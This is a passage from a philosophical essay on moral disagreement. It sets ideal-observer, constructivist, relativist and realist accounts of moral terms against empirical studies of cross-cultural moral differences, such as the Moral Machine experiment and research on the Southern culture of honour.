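We could avoid this by requiring the observer to be compassionate. But then we would have to decide how compassionate, and whether towards pigs as well as people, which is much the same question Jane and Eric started with.

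### What fully rational people would want

Michael Smith's definition, from his book *The Moral Problem* (1994), relies on reason instead of temperament. Roughly, an act is right if everyone would want it done in the circumstances, were they fully rational. (Smith adds that the wants must have a moral subject, such as people's flourishing or equal respect for them.)

Being fully rational in this sense is very demanding. According to Sobel's *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (1999), a person must have no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, reason and imagine well, be free of conditions such as depression, and care about making their desires coherent.

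Smith doesn't need rational people to have the same tastes, because he treats a person's tastes as part of their circumstances. If Eric loves steak and Jane can't stand it, they can still agree that anyone who loves steak has some reason to order it. But Jane may also have an ideal of not eating animals, meaning she wants not to eat them even if she comes to crave steak. Sobel points out that Smith's rational people would have to agree both about which preferences are mere tastes and about which ideals to hold. Jane and Eric would then have to agree on nearly everything they are arguing about.

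Smith included convergence in his definition because otherwise what is right would depend on the desires people happened to start with. *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith, 2024) explains that agreement among actual people isn't enough. If everyone alive wanted only as much pleasure in the world as possible, their agreement would be accidental, and a different population could have agreed on something else. Smith therefore requires that every possible rational being agree, and that they agree because reason requires it.

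*The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that because this definition requires unanimity, a single clear-headed villain who would still want to cheat after perfect deliberation could defeat it. Sobel objects that, on this view, if convergence failed, nobody would have a reason to do anything, not even to avoid pain or to choose an ice cream they like over one that disgusts them. He finds this hard to take seriously.

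Smith now accepts that he failed to show that rational people would converge. He imagines two excellent philosophers, "Shinger" and "Shcanlon" (based on the utilitarian Peter Singer and the contractualist T. M. Scanlon). Each works hard to make his own moral views coherent, considers the other's premises and finds satisfying grounds to reject them, so only one of them ends up a utilitarian.

To say which side of a moral disagreement reasoned badly, we need to know whose premises were credible. We can't identify credible premises by whether they lead to moral truth, because Smith defined moral truth by what good reasoners would agree on. In 1994, he suggested that the bad reasoners would be guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he now admits that he couldn't say what either fault was without assuming which conclusions were correct.

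### The role of "right" in a matured common morality

Frank Jackson, who developed his view with Philip Pettit, defines moral words by the part they play in what people already believe about morality. Jackson and Pettit call these beliefs folk morality and sort them into three kinds. Input clauses assign moral labels to acts; for example, killing is typically wrong. Internal clauses connect moral labels with one another. Output clauses connect moral beliefs with behaviour; for example, people who believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

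The definition uses a method that Frank Ramsey, Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis devised for scientific terms. Suppose folk morality contained only three sentences:

- Keeping a promise is usually right, and killing is usually wrong.
- No act is both right and wrong.
- People who believe an act is wrong tend to avoid it.

We replace "right" with x₁ and "wrong" with x₂ throughout. The result says that there are two properties, x₁ and x₂, such that keeping a promise usually has x₁, killing usually has x₂, no act has both, and people who believe an act has x₂ tend to avoid it. An act is right if it has x₁. This defines "right" without using any moral words. In general, where T is the whole theory and xᵢ takes the place of "right":

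y is right if and only if (∃x₁) … (∃xₙ) [y has xᵢ and T(x₁, …, xₙ)]

The symbol ∃ means "there is". Three sentences would fit far too many pairs of properties, but actual folk morality has many more. It also contains mistakes and contradictions, so Jackson bases the definition on mature folk morality, which is what people would converge on after enough criticism and reflection.

On this definition, Jane is right if eating meat has the property that fills the "wrong" role in mature folk morality. To find out, she and Eric should do roughly what moral philosophers do and compare theories by how well they fit considered judgments about cases, reasoning and motivation. Jackson and Pettit think the debate would be over if utilitarians explained away every famous counterexample to their theory. An attractive feature of the definition is that it explains why people argue about ethics by producing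 counterexamples.

Some critics object that the meaning of "wrong" stays fixed while people argue about whether killing is always wrong, so it can't depend on how the argument ends. Jackson and Pettit ask what else could fix the meaning. They compare "wrong" with "poisonous". Two people can disagree about which substances are poisonous only if they agree on what it takes to be poisonous. The villagers who argued about the mushroom did agree on this, since both meant that it would sicken or kill. It is less clear that Jane and Eric agree on what it takes for an act to be wrong.

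Jackson and Pettit give two answers to the problem of disagreement. The optimistic answer is that people will eventually converge. Jackson and Pettit remark that philosophers who write books to change people's minds must have some hope of this. The pessimistic answer is that there may be several mature moralities, similar but not identical. If so, moral words would differ slightly in meaning between people with different moralities. Most moral arguments would still be about something real, but some, possibly including the argument about meat, would be merely verbal.

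Moral Twin Earth raises the same difficulty in a more extreme form, because each planet could have its own mature morality. Elliott and Isserow argue in *Moral Kombat* that disagreement between communities is no special problem for definitions of this type. Jackson and Pettit similarly reply that on any theory of moral language, whether two people mean the same by "right" is an empirical question, much like those that compilers of bilingual dictionaries face. This is true, but a theory can still give the wrong answer. Jackson and Pettit's pessimistic answer implies that a dispute can be verbal even when both parties know all about each other's standards and still feel that they disagree.

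### Principles as the output of a procedure

Constructivists hold that what makes a moral principle correct is that a specified procedure would produce it. Similarly, nobody has a right to the prize in a fair lottery before the draw, and the winner gets that right because the draw picked them.

The procedures vary. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked which principles of justice people would choose for their society if they didn't know their position in it. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon proposed that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. David Gauthier imagined self-interested people bargaining over restraints that would benefit them all.

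Whether the procedure permits eating meat depends largely on who takes part in it. Pigs can't keep agreements, so Gauthier's bargainers gain nothing by making one with them and would have no reason to give up pork. Rawls's choosers know that they will be human. If we changed the procedure so that they might turn out to be pigs, they would probably ban most pig farms. Like the weights in a formula for intelligence, the participants are chosen in advance and largely determine the result, and Jane and Eric are likely to disagree about that choice too.

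Critics put this as a dilemma. If we choose a procedure because it is fair, we rely on a moral judgment the procedure didn't produce. If we choose it without moral assumptions, it may produce something that doesn't look much like morality. Smith gives two examples of the second problem. Gauthier's argument implies that only people whose intentions others can partly read have moral obligations. Gilbert Harman's implies that people have obligations only to those with whom they share an intention to cooperate, so a powerful and selfish man who needed nobody's help would have none.

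One response to moral disagreement is to find assumptions that anyone who acts must make. Kant attempted this, and Smith now attempts something similar. He points out that we can rank parasites by how well they live off their hosts without approving of any of them. He thinks we can likewise rank agents by how well they know the world and act on their reasons. In *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith (2025) uses this approach to defend two principles that people must weigh against each other, one resembling a duty-based principle and the other a utilitarian one. But it is hard to show that someone who is good at being an agent is also morally good, since an excellent parasite is not morally better than a feeble one.

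### If ideal judges never agreed

Firth, Smith and many constructivists define moral terms partly by agreement among idealized rather than actual people. Jane and Eric's disagreement is therefore no objection to these definitions, since neither of them is omniscient and Eric's liking for bacon may bias his judgment. Disagreement is a problem for the definitions only if it is radical, meaning that it would continue among ideal judges.

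If ideal judges would still disagree, one option is to keep the requirement of unanimity. Then nothing they disagree about is right or wrong, and if they disagree about everything, "right" and "wrong" are empty terms, like "phlogiston". Sobel suggests that Smith could limit this problem by applying the requirement to each act separately. Ideal judges might then agree that torturing a child for fun is wrong even if they never agreed about eating meat.

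The other option is to drop unanimity and let each person or group have its own ideal judges. Then "wrong" refers to one property when Jane uses it and to another when Eric does. Sharon Street, a constructivist, accepts something close to this. In her view, a person's reasons for action follow from their own values, once those values are coherent and well informed, so people with different values may have different reasons.

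These two results have very different implications for whether a moral term can have a universal definition. If the term is empty, nothing meets its definition, but everyone can still share its meaning, just as chemists who disagreed about phlogiston shared the meaning of that word. If the term refers to different properties for different groups, there may be no single account of what it refers to, although one rule could still fix the referent for each group. Someone who concludes from radical disagreement that "right" has no shared meaning has therefore assumed the second result and ignored the first.

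### Wong's pluralistic relativism

In *Natural Moralities* (2006), David Wong argues that morality has functions, and that these functions and human nature rule out some moralities but leave several adequate ones. He calls this view pluralistic relativism. Diets are similar in that human digestion rules out a diet of grass but allows many others, such as those based on rice, bread or fish, and no single one of these is the correct human diet.

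Wong thinks morality has two main functions. It enables people to live and work together by managing conflicts between their interests, and it guides individuals towards worthwhile lives. He thinks any adequate morality must include some norm of returning good for good, because few people will keep helping others who never help them. It must also be possible to justify its rules to the people who live under them without relying on falsehoods, which rules out a caste system that depends on telling the lowest caste that they are naturally inferior. And because people will always disagree about values, an adequate morality must encourage them to get along with those who disagree.

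These constraints allow more than one adequate morality. One might put duties to parents and community first, as Confucian traditions do, while another puts individual rights first. Wong thinks people who understand both can feel what he calls moral ambivalence. They see why reasonable people chose the other ranking and become less sure that their own is the only correct one.

On this account, a community of vegetarian Jains and a community of cattle herders could both have adequate moralities. If Jane belonged to the first and Eric to the second, she could truly say that eating meat is wrong and he could truly say that it isn't. But if no adequate morality permits people to enslave their neighbours, the claim that they may do so would be false in both communities.

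In Wong's theory, the functions of morality and the constraints on it are universal, and so is any moral claim that every adequate morality must include. These give a single standard for rejecting inadequate moralities. Adequate moralities can still rank the remaining values differently, and the theory has no universal standard for choosing among them. This fits the pattern of moral opinion rather well, since people tend to agree more about whether murder is wrong than about whether eating meat is.

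The theory's weakest step is from functions to constraints. Some slave-owning societies coordinated people's work for centuries. Wong can reject their moralities because those societies couldn't honestly justify slavery to the slaves. A critic can answer that honest justification is a moral value that cooperation doesn't strictly need. Wong could reply that people cooperate more willingly under rules they have good reason to accept, but that seems to make slavery worse only by degree, rather than simply inadequate.

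Jane instead objects that the suffering of pigs, which aren't partners in human cooperation, matters whether or not it affects how people get along. If she is right, a morality could pass a test based on what it does for people and still be badly wrong about animals.

### Truth without an agreed definition

Many realists avoid these difficulties by leaving agreement out of their account of moral truth. On their view, if eating meat is wrong, it is wrong whether or not Jane and Eric, or any ideal judges, would ever agree about it. Nor do they need an agreed definition of "wrong", just as people could recognize gold before chemists discovered its nature. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau note that some realists, including Shafer-Landau himself, have argued that realism may not require convergence even among idealized inquirers.

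If this answer is right, some moral truths might be impossible to discover. The philosopher David Wiggins held that if something is true, it will "under favourable circumstances command convergence". A realist can reject this principle, but if ideal reasoners could argue about meat forever without agreeing, Jane could be right and have no way of showing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on disagreement quotes Shafer-Landau's remark that a realism with inaccessible moral facts would have "about zero appeal".

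Realists therefore usually claim only that people can discover some moral truths in good conditions. They can add that a few moral questions have no determinate answer, perhaps because moral words are vague or some values cannot be compared. According to the encyclopedia entry, however, if the question about meat had no answer, careful thinkers would probably notice and suspend judgment, but many of them hold firm and opposite views about it.

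The realist answer shows that a term can have a correct standard without an agreed definition, but it gives no independent reason to think that "good" has such a standard.

### Moral fixed points

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau also defend a bolder form of realism, in which some moral claims are true because of the concepts they contain. They call these claims moral fixed points. Their examples include the claims that it is wrong to slaughter people for recreation, to humiliate others just for pleasure, or to break a promise merely for convenience when someone is relying on it. Another is that there is some moral reason to help people in distress when helping is easy and requires very little sacrifice. "Wrong" here means that there is a moral reason against the act, which a stronger consideration could outweigh.

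They give four signs that a claim is a conceptual truth:

- It is necessarily true, if it is true at all.
- It helps fix the boundaries of its subject.
- People who understand it would be baffled if someone denied it.
- People can know it just by understanding the concepts in it.

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau think the fixed points have all four. On their view, someone who rejects one of them is to that extent an incompetent moral thinker, and someone who rejects a large number isn't thinking about morality at all. Hare's islanders might be an example of the second case. If they collect scalps for sport and also approve of torture and humiliation for fun, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could say that the islanders' word for "good" doesn't express a moral concept, even though they use it to commend people.

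This idea puts some limit on moral disagreement, because people who deny most of the fixed points no longer count as parties to a moral dispute. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau say they see no widespread disagreement about the fixed points among people who fully grasp the concepts. This shows less than it seems to, because by their own account anyone who disagreed would not fully grasp the concepts. They also suggest that the disagreement between Kantians and followers of Nietzsche about how to live may not be a moral one.

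The fixed points don't settle the argument about meat. None of the examples concerns animals, and the one about slaughter mentions only persons, so Jane and Eric can both accept the whole list. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau say it is an open question how much more moral truth people can discover by starting from these claims.

In *The Moral Fixed Points*, Ingram doubts that any claim with real moral content could be a conceptual truth. Evers and Streumer (2016) develop this doubt in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?* by comparing moral claims with a claim about God. A Christian may think that a faith isn't Christianity if it denies that God rewards benevolence, but that doesn't make it a conceptual truth that God rewards benevolence, because God may not exist. At most, it is a conceptual truth that if God rewards anything, God rewards benevolence. Similarly, they argue, it is at most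 a conceptual truth that if anything is wrong, slaughtering people for recreation is. An error theorist can accept that and still deny that anything is wrong.

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could answer that wrongness, unlike God, requires nothing more to exist than acts like these. Evers and Streumer reply by imagining an "anti-moralist" who uses a rival concept, wrong-anti, to guide action and blame just as other people use "wrong". The anti-moralist regards it as a conceptual truth that stopping recreational slaughter is wrong-anti. If having a concept is enough to make such claims true, the anti-moralist's claim is as true as ours, and we need something beyond the two concepts to show which one people should live by.

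This seems to me the right place for a realist to worry, but the "if" version of the fixed points is still worth having.

It lets realists and error theorists agree that a code recommending slaughtering people for fun is not a rival account of moral goodness, even though they disagree about whether anything is morally good.

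## How much moral disagreement there is and what produces it

Definitions that appeal to ideal judges, such as Firth's and Smith's, face a problem only if some moral disagreement is radical. We can't observe ideal judges, so we have to start from disagreements among ordinary people and ask what causes them. Anthropologists and psychologists have found that people in very different societies value many of the same things but often disagree about which matter more.

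### Seven kinds of behaviour that people praise

John Locke wrote in 1690 that almost every moral principle is condemned by some society. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested this claim for seven kinds of behaviour. The seven come from their theory of morality-as-cooperation, which holds that morality is a collection of solutions to problems that come up when people could all gain by cooperating. For example, two herders who want the same pasture could fight over it, but both might be hurt, and the winner might lose more than the grass is worth. They avoid the fight if both follow the rule that whoever was there first keeps it. The theory therefore predicts that people everywhere will think it good to respect possession, and it predicts the same for the other six behaviours.

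The researchers searched an archive of ethnographies, which are anthropologists' descriptions of how particular peoples live. They found 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms in 60 societies, selected to represent the regions of the world. Two of the researchers read all the paragraphs and picked out the relevant ones. A third reader, who didn't know the hypothesis, then coded those separately. The three discussed their differences until they agreed.

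| Behaviour | Societies where they found it praised (of 60) | Favourable passages | Unfavourable passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 | 218 | 1 |
| Helping family | 47 | 214 | 0 |
| Helping one's group | 44 | 127 | 0 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 43 | 151 | 0 |
| Respecting superiors | 35 | 133 | 0 |
| Bravery | 32 | 101 | 0 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 9 | 17 | 0 |

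Of 962 observations, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk in the Pacific, where an anthropologist reported that people admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone. Seven other passages about Chuuk praised respect for property. The figure for dividing resources is low partly because the researchers counted only divisions that settled or prevented a dispute. They found plenty of praise for sharing in general.

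This is good evidence against Locke, though the method made favourable passages easier to find than unfavourable ones. The researchers counted a bare mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. They also found more of the seven values in societies that had more paragraphs in the archive, so some of the gaps in the table probably reflect what anthropologists happened to write down.

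A more important limit is that the categories are broad. Curry and colleagues note that societies varied considerably in who could own what, and that in some places people could own each other. A slaveholder and an abolitionist can both say that it is good to respect property, so we learn little about how far they agree from the fact that both say it.

Curry and colleagues think their theory could also explain what morality is, but several commentators on their paper doubted this. The psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that people everywhere have moral views about sex and about how to treat the dead, and that someone outraged by a man who has sex with a pig is not objecting to a failure to cooperate. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban cited laws against selling kidneys, which prevent exchanges that could benefit both buyer and seller. Curry and colleagues replied that disgust becomes a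 moral matter when it helps solve a problem of cooperation. For example, a neighbour who leaves a corpse unburied may spread disease.

That reply works for corpses, but it is harder to see what problem of cooperation a ban on kidney sales solves. And even if the theory predicted everything that people call good, we could still ask whether they were right. Whole societies have praised men for avenging insults to their families. The theory may explain why, but a person deciding whether to kill his sister's seducer needs to know whether killing him would be right.

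### Shared values with different weights

Curry and colleagues could record only whether a society valued something, not how much. They got the impression from the ethnographies that societies ranked the same values differently. In some, duties to family seemed to override duties to the group, while in others the reverse seemed true. Some peoples considered revenge an overwhelming obligation, and others gave it up to keep the peace.

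David Wong, in his comment on the paper, gave an example of disagreement within a single tradition. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. Xunzi, a later Confucian, said that a son should follow righteousness over his father when the two conflict. Both philosophers valued justice and loyalty to parents.

Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Two brothers discover that their father has stolen a sheep. They give each option the same scores, from 0 to 10, for how well it would serve loyalty and justice. But the elder gives loyalty 60 per cent of the weight and justice 40 per cent, while the younger does the reverse.

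| Option | Loyalty | Justice | Elder brother's total | Younger brother's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep quiet | 9 | 2 | 5.4 + 0.8 = 6.2 | 3.6 + 1.2 = 4.8 |
| Report him | 1 | 8 | 0.6 + 3.2 = 3.8 | 0.4 + 4.8 = 5.2 |

The elder brother keeps quiet and the younger goes to the magistrate. Keeping quiet scores higher whenever loyalty has more than 3/7 of the weight (about 43 per cent), so a fairly small difference in weights can produce opposite verdicts. Few people add up scores when they make moral decisions, and some treat certain duties as absolute. The example shows only that people can agree about which considerations matter and still disagree about what to do.

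*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest body of data on this question. The data come from an online game that asked players which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should save. The groups varied in nine ways, including size, age, and whether they were crossing the road legally. More than two million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million choices.

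Worldwide, the strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Participants were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones.

Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by their patterns of choices and found three clusters. The "Western" cluster contained North America and much of Europe. The "Eastern" cluster included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the "Southern" cluster consisted of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Participants in the Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for saving humans over pets and an unusually strong preference for saving women.

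People in countries with more economic inequality were more inclined to spare characters of high social status. People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

The three clusters differ mostly in how strongly people held the same preferences, so calling them rival moralities would overstate the disagreement. Before grouping the countries, Awad and colleagues rescaled the nine preferences to have the same spread. This is a sensible way to find patterns, but it makes small differences between countries look as large as big ones. The sample is also a problem, because people chose to take part and needed internet access. A forced choice between two groups of strangers also leaves out most of what people argue about, including promises, family and sex.

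Two surveys published in 2025 link moral disagreement to differences in priorities. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* covers 150 norms of ordinary behaviour and 25,422 people in 90 societies, and traces differences between societies to what each prioritizes. *Cultural and personal values interact to predict divorce* reports that people are more likely to think divorce justifiable if their country emphasizes autonomy, or if they personally value pleasure and choosing for themselves more. People who value tradition and conformity more are less likely to think so. These disagreements could arise even if hardly anyone in either group thought freedom or tradition worthless.

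### Four decades of growing differences

The World Values Survey has surveyed adults around the world since 1981. By 2022 it had covered 76 countries at least twice, with about 406,000 respondents, and had asked 40 questions about values every time. On 27 of the 40, countries' average answers moved further apart.

Countries diverged most on questions about tolerance and obedience. The spread of national averages grew by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 61 per cent on whether euthanasia is. Between each country's first and most recent surveys, the share of respondents who named obedience as an important quality for children to learn fell from 39 to 18 per cent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan. Much of the overall change came from rich Western countries becoming more permissive while average views in Asia and Africa stayed about the same.

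Among 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, values differed more in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the differences did not clearly grow further in the 2010s. Neighbouring countries became more alike over the whole period, so the world may be dividing into regions more than into separate nations.

These results may not conflict with those of Curry and colleagues, who found the same values praised in every region, because the two sets of researchers asked different things. Respondents to the World Values Survey could choose at most five qualities for children from a longer list. An Australian who leaves out obedience may still prefer obedient children to disobedient ones, but think that independence and imagination matter more. The questions about homosexuality, euthanasia and divorce are more direct, because respondents said how far each could be justified, but their average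 answers don't show how they reached their conclusions.

### Whether intentions matter everywhere

Most people in Europe or North America would judge a man less harshly for poisoning a village well by accident than for doing it on purpose. Psychologists had often assumed that people everywhere would do the same. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested this assumption with 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small traditional societies of hunter-gatherers, herders and small-scale farmers, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural European community.

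Each participant heard four short stories, in which someone hit another person, poisoned a well, stole a bag or broke a food taboo. In some versions the person acted deliberately or had a motive. In others the act was an accident, or the person had a reason not to do it. Participants said how bad the act was, whether the person should be punished, and what others would think of that person.

Overall, intention or motive multiplied the odds of a one-point harsher judgment by about five. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and was not significant overall among the Himba, herders in southern Africa, or on Yasawa, an island in Fiji. It also varied with the offence, multiplying the odds by 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning and only 1.5 for the food taboo.

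The excuses people accepted also varied. People in every society were more lenient towards someone who struck another person in self-defence, or to reach a bucket of water and put out a fire. In Los Angeles, but not on Yasawa, people were also much more lenient if the attacker was insane or had wrongly thought he was stopping a fight.

This apparent disagreement about something as basic as what makes a person blameworthy might come from different beliefs about how well we can know other minds. Yasawa is in a part of the Pacific where, in some contexts, people think it improper to speculate about other people's reasons. Someone who grew up with that norm may be reluctant to base a judgment on a stranger's intentions, even when a researcher states what they were. People in Los Angeles also ignore intentions in some cases, as when a driver who didn't mean to speed gets a ticket.

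The samples were small, about 32 people per society, and in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, published by Cognition and Culture, the anthropologist Dan Sperber complained of "many serious theoretical and methodological weaknesses" in the study. Still, if intention mattered greatly for every kind of harm in every society, the results should have been much more uniform. They are consistent with the weaker claim that people everywhere sometimes take a person's reasons into account.

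In another story, a man hits a weaker person because he sincerely believes it is praiseworthy to toughen up the weak. None of the societies studied treated this belief as an excuse. Barrett and colleagues suggest that some form of belief in objective morality may be close to universal. The result counts against the idea that people judge each person by that person's own standards. But the man was also defying the prevailing view in his community, so a relativist who thinks morality depends on the community would condemn him too.

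### The Hopi and their birds

A researcher looking for a radical disagreement has to rule out other explanations for a difference in moral views. The philosopher Richard Brandt tried to do this among the Hopi, a Native American people in Arizona, and published the results in 1954. Hopi children sometimes caught small birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds soon died. The adults Brandt spoke to didn't object, but he expected most white Americans to think it wrong.

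Brandt looked for a factual belief that could explain the difference, such as a Hopi belief that birds feel no pain or that a bird killed in this way is rewarded after death. He found none, and if anything the Hopi seemed to think of animals as closer to humans than white Americans did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on disagreement, he concluded that the two groups differed in their basic moral attitudes.

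The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams argued in 1997 that a conclusion like this is much harder to establish than it looks. To show that two peoples disagree about an act, we need to know that they understand the act the same way. A Hopi father watching his son with a bird might see the boy learning about animals, while a visitor sees him torturing one. Asking whether birds feel pain would not reveal that difference. She also doubted that a few informants can speak for a whole culture, since its members disagree with one another and some may be critics of the practice.

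Her objection is strong against anyone who treats the case as proof. Brandt could rule out only the explanations he thought of, and as an outsider to the Hopi he might have missed the right one. But taken too far, the objection would make it impossible to discover any basic disagreement, because one can always suggest that the two sides see the act differently. At some point, seeing a bird's suffering as a minor part of what is happening may just be caring less about it.

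### Honour in the American South

Psychologists have studied a similar difference under more controlled conditions. White men in the American South have a higher rate of homicides arising from arguments than white men in the North, but not of homicides committed during another crime such as a robbery. Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen attribute this to a culture of honour, in which a man who lets an insult pass loses standing. Many early settlers in the South came from herding regions on the edges of Britain, where law enforcement was scarce and a thief could drive off a family's entire wealth in one night. A reputation for violent retaliation helped keep thieves away.

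*Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (1996), by Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues, reports three experiments comparing white male students at the University of Michigan who had grown up in the North or the South. An actor bumped into some of the students as they walked down a corridor and called them an "asshole". The others walked down it without incident.

- In the first experiment, with 83 students, each participant finished a story in which a man makes passes at another man's fiancée. Among southerners, 75 per cent of those the actor had insulted wrote an ending with violence or a threat of it, compared with 20 per cent of the others. Among northerners, the figures were 41 and 55 per cent.
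- In the second, with 173 students, the researchers measured cortisol, a hormone associated with stress. It rose by 79 per cent in insulted southerners and 42 per cent in other southerners. In northerners it rose by 33 per cent with the insult and 39 per cent without.
- In the third, with 148 students, a very large man then walked straight towards the participant down a corridor too narrow for both. Southerners normally stepped aside when he was 108 inches away (about 2.7 metres), but insulted southerners waited until he was 37 inches away. The insult made little difference to northerners.

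Several other measures showed no effect. Insulted southerners were no more willing than others to accept electric shocks to show toughness, and no more likely to see hostility in photographs of faces. Replication Index's *Social Psychology Textbook audiT* (2019) criticizes a textbook for stating that insulted southerners usually showed a flash of anger, since none of the three experiments found a statistically significant difference in anger. Cohen and colleagues had themselves advised caution about the emotional reactions. They also noted that well-off students who had left the South to study in Michigan don't represent southern white men in general, but they expected a representative sample to show larger differences.

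A more basic problem for metaethics is that a man's cortisol level isn't a moral opinion. A southerner might feel his heart pound at an insult and still think it wrong to hit someone over it.

Two other studies are more relevant because they concern how people judge violence. In *Field Experiments Examining the Culture of Honor*, Nisbett and Cohen sent employers across the United States letters in which a job applicant said he had killed a man in a conflict over honour. Companies in the South and West were more likely than northern ones to reply with understanding. In surveys, southern white men were more likely than others to say that a man may kill to defend his house, and to approve of a man punching a drunk who bumped into him and his wife. They were no more likely to approve of violence in general.

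The philosophers John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich have proposed this as a plausible case of radical disagreement. Northerners and southerners know much the same facts about insults and fights, and neither side seems obviously more biased or confused. If so, we have no reason to expect the disagreement to disappear under ideal conditions. Their conclusion is tentative, and there are several ways to dispute it.

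One explanation is that the disagreement comes from different facts, or from facts that used to hold. Violent retaliation made some sense for a herder with no sheriff nearby. A modern southerner may have inherited the norm without the reason for it, and might give it up if he thought about where it came from. But he might also think that a man should defend his honour whether or not it protects his cattle. We would have to ask him which is true.

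Another defence is that the two sides share their basic values, as C. D. Meyers has argued about documented disagreements of this kind. Northerners and southerners, for example, may both value courage, safety and respect. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a doctoral dissertation, replies that this defence would commit moral realists to more agreement about values than exists. The example of the brothers and the sheep suggests a further reply, that two people can share every value and still disagree about something those values don't settle.

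The objection philosophers have discussed most is that ordinary northerners and southerners haven't reflected enough. Simon Fitzpatrick points out that nobody in these studies had worked through their moral views by reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting one's principles and one's judgments about particular cases until they fit together. This is a fair objection to calling the disagreement radical, since careful reflection is one of the ideal conditions. But it doesn't show that reflection would bring the two sides together, and the dissertation argues that reflection probably wouldn't.

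### Five sources of disagreement

People can reach opposite moral conclusions for several reasons, and each calls for a different kind of evidence.

Some moral disagreements come from different beliefs about the facts. Suppose the elders of a village forbid pregnant women to eat eggs because they believe that eggs deform the child. A visiting doctor who objects to the rule may share their values. To test this explanation, a researcher can give both sides the same evidence and see whether they come to agree, or ask the elders whether the rule would still be right if eggs were harmless. Neither test is perfect. Some people who hear that their factual belief is false keep the moral rule and look for another fact to support it, which suggests that the first belief wasn't their reason for the rule.

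Some apparent moral disagreements may come from different circumstances. People may accept polygamy in a society where wars have killed many of the young men and left women with no way to support themselves outside marriage, while people elsewhere condemn it. If each side is judging only what is right in its own conditions, they are not disagreeing. J. L. Mackie recognized this possibility but thought it explained little of the moral variation between societies. A researcher could test for it by describing one society's conditions to people from both and asking what people there should do. If both groups give the same answer, they probably share a more basic principle.

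**Self-interest.** In an experiment that Smith and Kurzban describe, two players earned money together, but one did three times as much work. That player thought it fairer to split the money in proportion to the work, while the other thought an equal split was fairer. Both ideas of fairness are recognizable, and each player favoured the one that paid them more. Researchers can detect this influence by assigning people roles at random, or by asking people with nothing at stake. It is harder to remove from real disputes about taxes or slavery, where people have lived in their roles for years and their whole view of the world may have adapted to those roles.

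Some moral disagreement comes from bias and poor reasoning. A juror may judge a foreign defendant more harshly than a local one for the same offence, and researchers can test for this by changing only the defendant's name. Many cases are less clear. Someone moved by a photograph of a starving child might be letting emotion distort their judgment, or might be noticing for the first time how bad starvation is.

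If two people agree about the facts and the circumstances, have nothing to gain and reason equally well, but still disagree, the remaining explanation is that their basic values differ, either in what they value or in how much weight they give it. Researchers usually infer this by ruling out other explanations, as Brandt did, so the inference is only as reliable as their search for alternatives. They can support it more directly by showing that a person gives a value the same priority across many unrelated cases. But even a stable priority may depend on something other than basic values. For example, someone may always put family first because nobody else could be trusted where they grew up.

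Most real disagreements probably have several of these sources at once, and the sources affect one another. A factory owner who profits from child labour has a motive to believe that work doesn't harm children. If we gave him better evidence and he ignored it, we still wouldn't know whether the cause was different values or self-interest.

### Why nobody has measured radical disagreement

Nobody knows how much moral disagreement is radical. It could be a twentieth or most of it. One reason is that the same verdict can have different causes. If the younger brother learns that the magistrate usually keeps recovered sheep for himself, he might lower his score for how well reporting would serve justice from 8 to 6. His total for reporting then falls from 5.2 to 4.0, below the 4.8 for silence. He now agrees with his elder brother, although neither has changed his weights. Someone who had heard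 only their verdicts couldn't have told whether they had disagreed about loyalty or about how the magistrate behaves.

Most existing data records people's moral verdicts without establishing the reasons for them. Awad and colleagues recorded what participants chose, and the World Values Survey recorded what respondents considered justifiable. Barrett and colleagues came closer to identifying reasons, because they changed one feature of a story at a time and could see how much it affected people's judgments. They still could not tell whether a difference between people in Los Angeles and Yasawa would remain after both groups learned more and reflected further.

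A study designed for the purpose would first have to check that both sides were talking about the same thing, then give everyone the same relevant facts, remove any personal stake, correct for bias, and allow enough time for careful reflection, which might be years. Some philosophers look instead at disputes among themselves, since they have already spent years studying one another's arguments. Brian Leiter infers from such disputes that there are no objective reasons for action, but the 2023 dissertation argues that philosophers disagree because they have different evidence. Two philosophers who have read the same journals throughout their careers may still have had quite different experiences of illness, poverty or raising children.

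The hardest problem is deciding what counts as a shortcoming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls confident estimates of radical disagreement premature, because philosophers disagree about whether emotion distorts moral judgment and about what proper reflection involves. Some of these disputes are themselves moral, so researchers may have to take a side in a disagreement in order to classify it. If they decide that an ideal judge must be impartial, they will treat the elder brother's special concern for his father as a bias, and the brothers' disagreement won't count as radical. If they decide instead that a good son should give his father's interests extra weight, the elder brother has made no mistake, and the disagreement may be radical.

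## Whether moral disagreement can be resolved and what follows if it cannot

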